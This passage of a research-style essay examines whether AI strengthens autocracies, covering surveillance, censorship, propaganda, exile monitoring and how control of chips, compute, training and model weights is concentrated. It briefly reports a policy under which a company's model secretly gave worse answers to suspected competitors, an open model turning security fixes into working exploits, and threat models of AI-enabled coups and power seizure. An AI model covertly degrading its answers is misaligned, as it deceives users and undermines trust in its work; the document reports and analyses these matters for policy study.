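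A rise in protests does not prove that surveillance is failing, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests in one year and 1,500 a few years later, after the police install a new system. If a property slump doubled the number of people with a reason to protest, there might have been 2,000 protests without the system, so it prevented a quarter of them. If the number of people with a reason grew by only half, the system prevented none. The estimate in *AI-tocracy* is therefore consistent with a rising number of protests.

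Protests in China are also hard to count, because a monitor outside the country can record only those that leave some trace, such as a video that someone saves before the censors delete it. If more people film protests, or the monitor gets better at finding the videos, the count rises even if the number of protests does not. Studies like *AI-tocracy* avoid part of this problem by comparing places with more and less surveillance at the same time.

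Iran shows the limits of AI surveillance. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance doesn't guarantee enforcement, because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides, though in Iran enough of them obeyed.

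### What a frightened population tells a computer

Autocrats have always had trouble finding out what is going on, because people hide their opinions and officials hide their failures. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI could make this problem worse. A machine learning system trains on records that fear and censorship have distorted. The ruler acts on its results, which distorts the next set of records, and he becomes more confident because the results seem to confirm his views.

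Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested part of this idea on Chinese censorship. The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less its software can learn from them. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). He found that AI was less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people start saying what they think and a censor needs it most.

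Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped. As Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains, Yang's models improved significantly only when he added Twitter posts in which Chinese speakers discussed similar subjects without censorship. So a censor can learn from uncensored speech abroad. This weakens the dilemma considerably, because a dictator can't remove all the useful examples from the foreign internet and has no reason to want to.

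*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an article by Law for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes how Chinese users also adapt to censorship by inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. Software that has learned only older code words will miss the new ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that even with honest data, a system for finding dissidents would flag many innocent people. Suppose a city of 1 million people has 100 serious dissidents, and the system judges 99% of people correctly. It finds 99 of the dissidents, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a dissident. The police could flag fewer innocent people by making the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more dissidents, while making it more sensitive would anger more innocent people.

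The figures depend on the system's accuracy, so their conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. A system that judged 99.99% of people correctly would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000. Even the weaker system gives the police a list on which dissidents are about a hundred times more common than in the city as a whole, so officers can check it by hand. A ruler also may not mind the mistakes much if they make everyone else more careful.

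The argument is strongest for predicting who will become a threat. It has little bearing on finding a known person, as the Moscow police did with Nikolay Glukhin, because they already had his picture. Facial recognition in China has mostly been used to find known people, which may be why Beraja and colleagues found an effect.

Better software does not stop officials from falsifying data. During the pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a green, yellow or red health code that decided where people could go. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of angry bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. The officials were using a public health system to hide a local scandal, and anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have seen an outbreak of disease.

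### Whether newer models help

Yang's experiments used systems that learned to censor mainly from labelled examples. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text from many countries before a censor instructs them. They can often infer a new euphemism's meaning from context, and an official can describe a forbidden topic in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of posts about it. So newer models probably ease the problem when the task is recognising what people write.

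There is some evidence that censors, or companies working for them, are interested in using language models. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, prepared for a language model that was meant to flag posts on subjects such as corruption, labour disputes and Taiwan. One example was an old saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a leader when he loses power. A list of banned words would miss it. The leak does not show how well the system worked or who was using it.

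AI that can recognise dissent in posts doesn't help a government if people are afraid to post it. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data is not enough to solve this problem. This still seems right for public opinion, but a government can also use other kinds of data. Payment records and phone locations show what people do, and are inconvenient to fake every day. People also ask chatbots questions they would never post in public. Chinese rules require generative AI services to verify users' identities, so the authorities could in principle learn who is asking what. Once users suspected this, they would probably become more careful with chatbots too.

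The same rules require human review of politically sensitive functions, and companies must tell the regulator when they change important algorithms. A chatbot that gives millions of people the approved answer resembles German radio after January 1933 in that one authority decides what content is allowed. Nobody has yet measured the effect of such chatbots on public opinion as carefully as economists measured the effect of radio.

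The influence can also cross borders. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a colleague point out that models built in democracies train partly on text that censorship and propaganda have shaped. Propagandists may therefore reach foreign readers through chatbots that their governments do not own.

### Propaganda and exiles

Language models make propaganda easier to produce. In "Generative Propaganda" (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones. The study does not show that the site changed anyone's vote, and the extra articles had to compete with everything else online.

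The Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) reports that Russia is spending $29 million on AI-powered censorship. That would pay for about one surveillance contract, since the typical Chinese export deal in Beraja and colleagues' data was worth $22.5 million.

The clearest new ability AI has given autocratic governments may be monitoring people who have left the country. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) uses the term "digital transnational repression" for governments' use of digital technology to monitor or threaten exiles. Such monitoring used to require staff who could read the languages and follow the politics of every country where exiles lived. A language model can translate and summarise a whole community's posts in one afternoon.

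In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to help write and debug software for monitoring social media. According to the users' sales material, the software looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese authorities, though OpenAI could not confirm this. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies should do more to curb such misuse. But companies can monitor only the use of their own services, not a model that a ministry runs on its own computers.

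### Elected governments

Democracies use many of the same tools. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) finds that both democratic and autocratic governments are using technology in ways that erode human rights. According to Anna (2026) in *The global net*, a newsletter on surveillance, police in India used facial recognition to identify people on their way to protests and arrest them before they arrived. British police recently used live facial recognition at a football match between Chelsea and Tottenham. American police departments are using AI to write reports and sort evidence, and *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) finds that they have adopted it faster than anyone has written rules for it.

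The Indian arrests are the most worrying of these, because they did what Beraja and colleagues think facial recognition does in China. Someone the police stop on the morning of a march needs a court that will hear her case quickly, because an election every five years gives her little protection.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. That September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the constitution by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. By then some students had spent weeks in detention. Courts can limit what a government does with such a system, but they usually act after the government has used it.

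### Activists

Opponents of autocratic governments use AI too. HRF's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) says that only two years earlier AI had seemed to help dictators and hurt dissidents, and argues that AI agents are now helping dissidents. An agent can do work that a small group could never hire staff to do, such as translating testimony or searching thousands of leaked documents. HRF supports such activists, so it has reason to be hopeful, and examples of useful work do not show whether dissidents are gaining faster than governments.

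Others think governments are still well ahead. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, says that activists often lack the money and training to use AI, while their governments have plenty of both. Falling prices will make AI easier for activists to afford. They also help the police, but a group that couldn't afford any AI tools before may gain more from a cheap one than a ministry that already had an expensive one.

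Safety is a harder problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that the most capable American models run on company servers, so activists have to hand over sensitive material to use them. Many of the models they could run themselves come from China and are difficult to check for hidden restrictions. Activists who choose the wrong model may go to prison, a greater risk than police take when they buy software they may have to replace.

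After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, when the government was arresting reporters, several Venezuelan news organisations began presenting their work through two AI-generated newsreaders. The broadcasts needed little money and let reporters keep publishing without showing their faces. Nicolás Maduro still began another term as president in January 2025.

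## How far control over AI itself can be spread

Activists who use AI usually depend on a model that someone else trained and hardware that someone else owns. Better design could remove some of that dependence, though more at some layers of AI than at others. The layers are chips, data centres, training, trained weights, running copies and applications. Control of earlier systems tended to become concentrated again at whichever layer their designers had left unprotected, so spreading control of one layer may achieve little if a few companies or governments control another.

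### Chips

Nvidia, which made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, designs its chips but has Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them. Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. In the wider market of companies that only manufacture other firms' designs, TSMC took 75% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73%, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

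Nvidia's share may fall, because its biggest customers are becoming its competitors. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, while designing chips to replace it. According to Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Google's own chips are growing quickly. You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that shipments in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 2 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.)

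This competition makes chip design less concentrated, but mostly by strengthening companies that are very large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. TSMC makes chips for both Google and Nvidia. If someone published a good chip design, more firms could compete with those two companies, but they would still need a factory to make the chips.

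Governments can control hardware more easily than any other part of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large clusters of chips are easy to detect and that an authority can deny people access to them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. They discuss requiring several parties to approve risky training runs. That would spread authority over the chips even if their ownership stayed concentrated, unless one ruler appointed all the approvers. They also warn that such controls could centralise power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

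### Data centres

Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably own a little over half of the world's AI compute, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that those three together with Meta and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs say that the three control over two-thirds, which is probably too high.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic probably to more than 1 million, but they owned very little of this capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI explains elsewhere.

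Renting computing power from several suppliers protects an AI company if one of them cuts it off, but protects it much less from the American government, because the five largest owners of computing power are all American. A law could require cloud companies to serve any lawful customer on equal terms and to get a court order before disconnecting one. This would help customers such as newspapers and universities, but almost only in countries with independent courts.

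### Training

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars in total, compared with a reported $100 million or more for GPT-4.

One proposed remedy is to train a model on machines in many places with many owners. This is difficult because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. A connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours to send an update of that size, and in ordinary training the machines exchange updates at every step, for many thousands of steps. Distributed methods compress the updates and send them less often, which makes training somewhat less efficient.

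They have worked, but on a fairly small scale. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Templar published Covenant-72B, which volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters times the tokens:

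6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used. But Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, and, more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. So the volunteers' run used about a twelfth as much computation as Kimi's and a thousandth as much as Grok's.

Even a much larger training run on volunteers' machines might not spread control very far, because the organisers usually choose the data and the model's design. A company can also train a model across several of its own data centres without sharing any decisions. And if developers could train powerful models on thousands of scattered machines, a rule requiring several parties to approve large training runs would be hard to enforce.

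### Model weights

Open-weight models have come closest to spreading control of AI. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot change or withdraw their copies.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best open model as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a lag of 93 days. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

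How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a different test, found that the lag had not shrunk further.

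These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations only. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards, and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. That month Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also held internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, an open model that seems three months behind the company is six months behind.

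The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lag of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. If a model's strength doubled every year, a developer three months ahead would have a model about 1.2 times as strong as its rival's. If strength doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as strong.

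Cotra would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. This would reduce the danger that one company's staff have abilities nobody else can match. But the company would still run the model, and customers could only use it. Selling access would also spread any dangerous abilities that had led the company to hold the model back.

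Downloading a model's weights gives people only partial control. They can run and adapt the model, but usually cannot reproduce it or check what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Fuller openness is possible, since a Swiss public consortium published its model's weights, data and training code. Users of open models also depend on someone paying to train the next one.

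### Running copies

Two parties with the same model weights can differ enormously in what they can do with them. AISI estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, costs $46. At roughly that price, a group of activists spending $4,600 a month could afford about 100 runs a month, while a ministry spending $4.6 million could afford about 100,000.

Suppose reading a city's building contracts takes 100 runs. One run is also enough to read a month of messages from 1,000 people, at 100,000 tokens per person.

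| Job | Runs needed | Time for the group | Time for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the city's contracts | 100 | One month | About 43 minutes |
| Read a month of messages from 50 million people | 50,000 | Nearly 42 years | About 15 days |

If a model's weights are published, a small group and a government ministry can both use it to find a corrupt contract, and the ministry gains little by finding it sooner. But only the ministry can run enough copies to read everyone's messages as fast as people write them. Publishing the weights therefore helps a small group most with jobs of a fixed size, such as checking a contract, translating testimony or preparing an appeal. It helps much less when the work grows with the population, or when each side's copies compete with the other's, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

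If both parties' capacity grows at the same rate, the ministry will still have a thousand times as many copies as the group. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is increasing. At that rate, after a year the group could do 460 runs a month and the ministry 460,000. The group could then take on some fixed-size jobs that were previously too large for it.

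Public institutions could narrow the gap by sharing hardware. For example, a parliament could reserve part of the state's data centres for its auditors, the courts and an ombudsman, and forbid ministers from taking it back. Small organisations could also pool their money, though someone would have to run the pool.

Some models are small enough to run without a data centre. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fitted on a consumer graphics chip in August 2025 were a year or less behind the best models overall. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model for a single such chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best for a single server 10 points below.

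When a model runs on a phone, no AI company has a record of the owner's questions. But the phone's maker can still restrict what software it runs, and the police can seize the phone. A phone also runs one small model slowly, so phones do little to offset a ministry's ability to run many more copies of a model.

### Applications

Developers have a real choice of models. OpenRouter is a service that passes their requests to whichever model they pick. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of them. The figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, not direct use of ChatGPT or Gemini.

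Many people use open models through hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A host can log requests or refuse a customer, but the customer can take the same model to another host, which is impossible with a closed model. Intermediaries can become concentrated too. For example, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August.

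### Who else gets the weights

Anyone, including an interior ministry, can download an open model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. In 2025, the Chinese state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. These cases confirm that armies want open models, but they don't show how much armies gain from them.

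Publication probably made less difference with DeepSeek, because China's government could have obtained a Chinese company's model anyway. Publication matters more to autocracies that have no leading AI developer under their control, and to their opponents.

The best open models once came from America and Europe, but the leading releases of 2026 are Chinese, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). If the Chinese government told its companies to stop publishing models, people could keep the ones they had but would depend on American developers for new ones. The best American open model is about three months further behind.

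Keeping a model closed does not reliably keep it from governments either. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to compel it. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. Spies may also steal closed models. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the FBI arrested an alleged spy whom OpenAI had discovered. A government that seizes or steals a closed model may have it to itself, whereas an open model is also available to that government's opponents.

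### Is wide access safe?

AISI accepts that open models have real benefits, but warns that publication is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor private copies. The danger is already practical. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

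Konwinski takes AI's dangers seriously but thinks concentrating control is a poor answer to them. He describes an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to secretly worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need a few companies' approval to do important work. He argues that safety comes from letting many people find mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. He wants a well-funded research commons with its own compute, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

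The example of aviation only partly supports his argument, because investigators publish what they learn from crashes, but regulators also decide which aircraft may fly. Open discussion of mistakes works best when no single mistake can be catastrophic.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers giving everyone access to superintelligence. He too fears concentrated power, because people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it. But he warns that its builder might refuse to share it, that a few malicious users could do catastrophic damage if attack is easier than defence, and that many competing systems might fight or threaten one another.

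He sketches a gradual alternative in which everyone gets an AI assistant, developers improve it slightly, everyone gets the new version, and the process repeats. Each improvement must be small enough that the new systems could not defeat all the old ones combined. If strength equals the number of copies times their quality, a developer with 20% of the world's copies could outmatch everyone else once its new model was more than four times as good. With half the copies, any improvement would be enough. Concentrated data centres therefore make the plan much harder to carry out.

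Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the builder's refusal to share, and doubts that it would help with malicious users. The plan would also need an international agreement, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down anyone who cheats. He would rather use such an agreement to pause development.

### A forecast

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 November 2026, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met, the chance that they are met and this outcome follows is 11.5%. The figures combine one person's intuitions with a simple model, and the ranges are wide.

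The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government.

If that is right, dividing AI among more companies would not be enough, because a head of government might need only one of them. Courts, legislatures and other parts of the state would need capable AI that the head of government could not switch off. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) similarly lists empowering multiple actors as one of its remedies.

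Open weights could help or hinder the autocratic route. If democracies lead, publishing their best models helps an autocracy catch up. If an autocracy leads, its rivals benefit from whatever its companies publish, but its government can stop them from publishing whenever it chooses.
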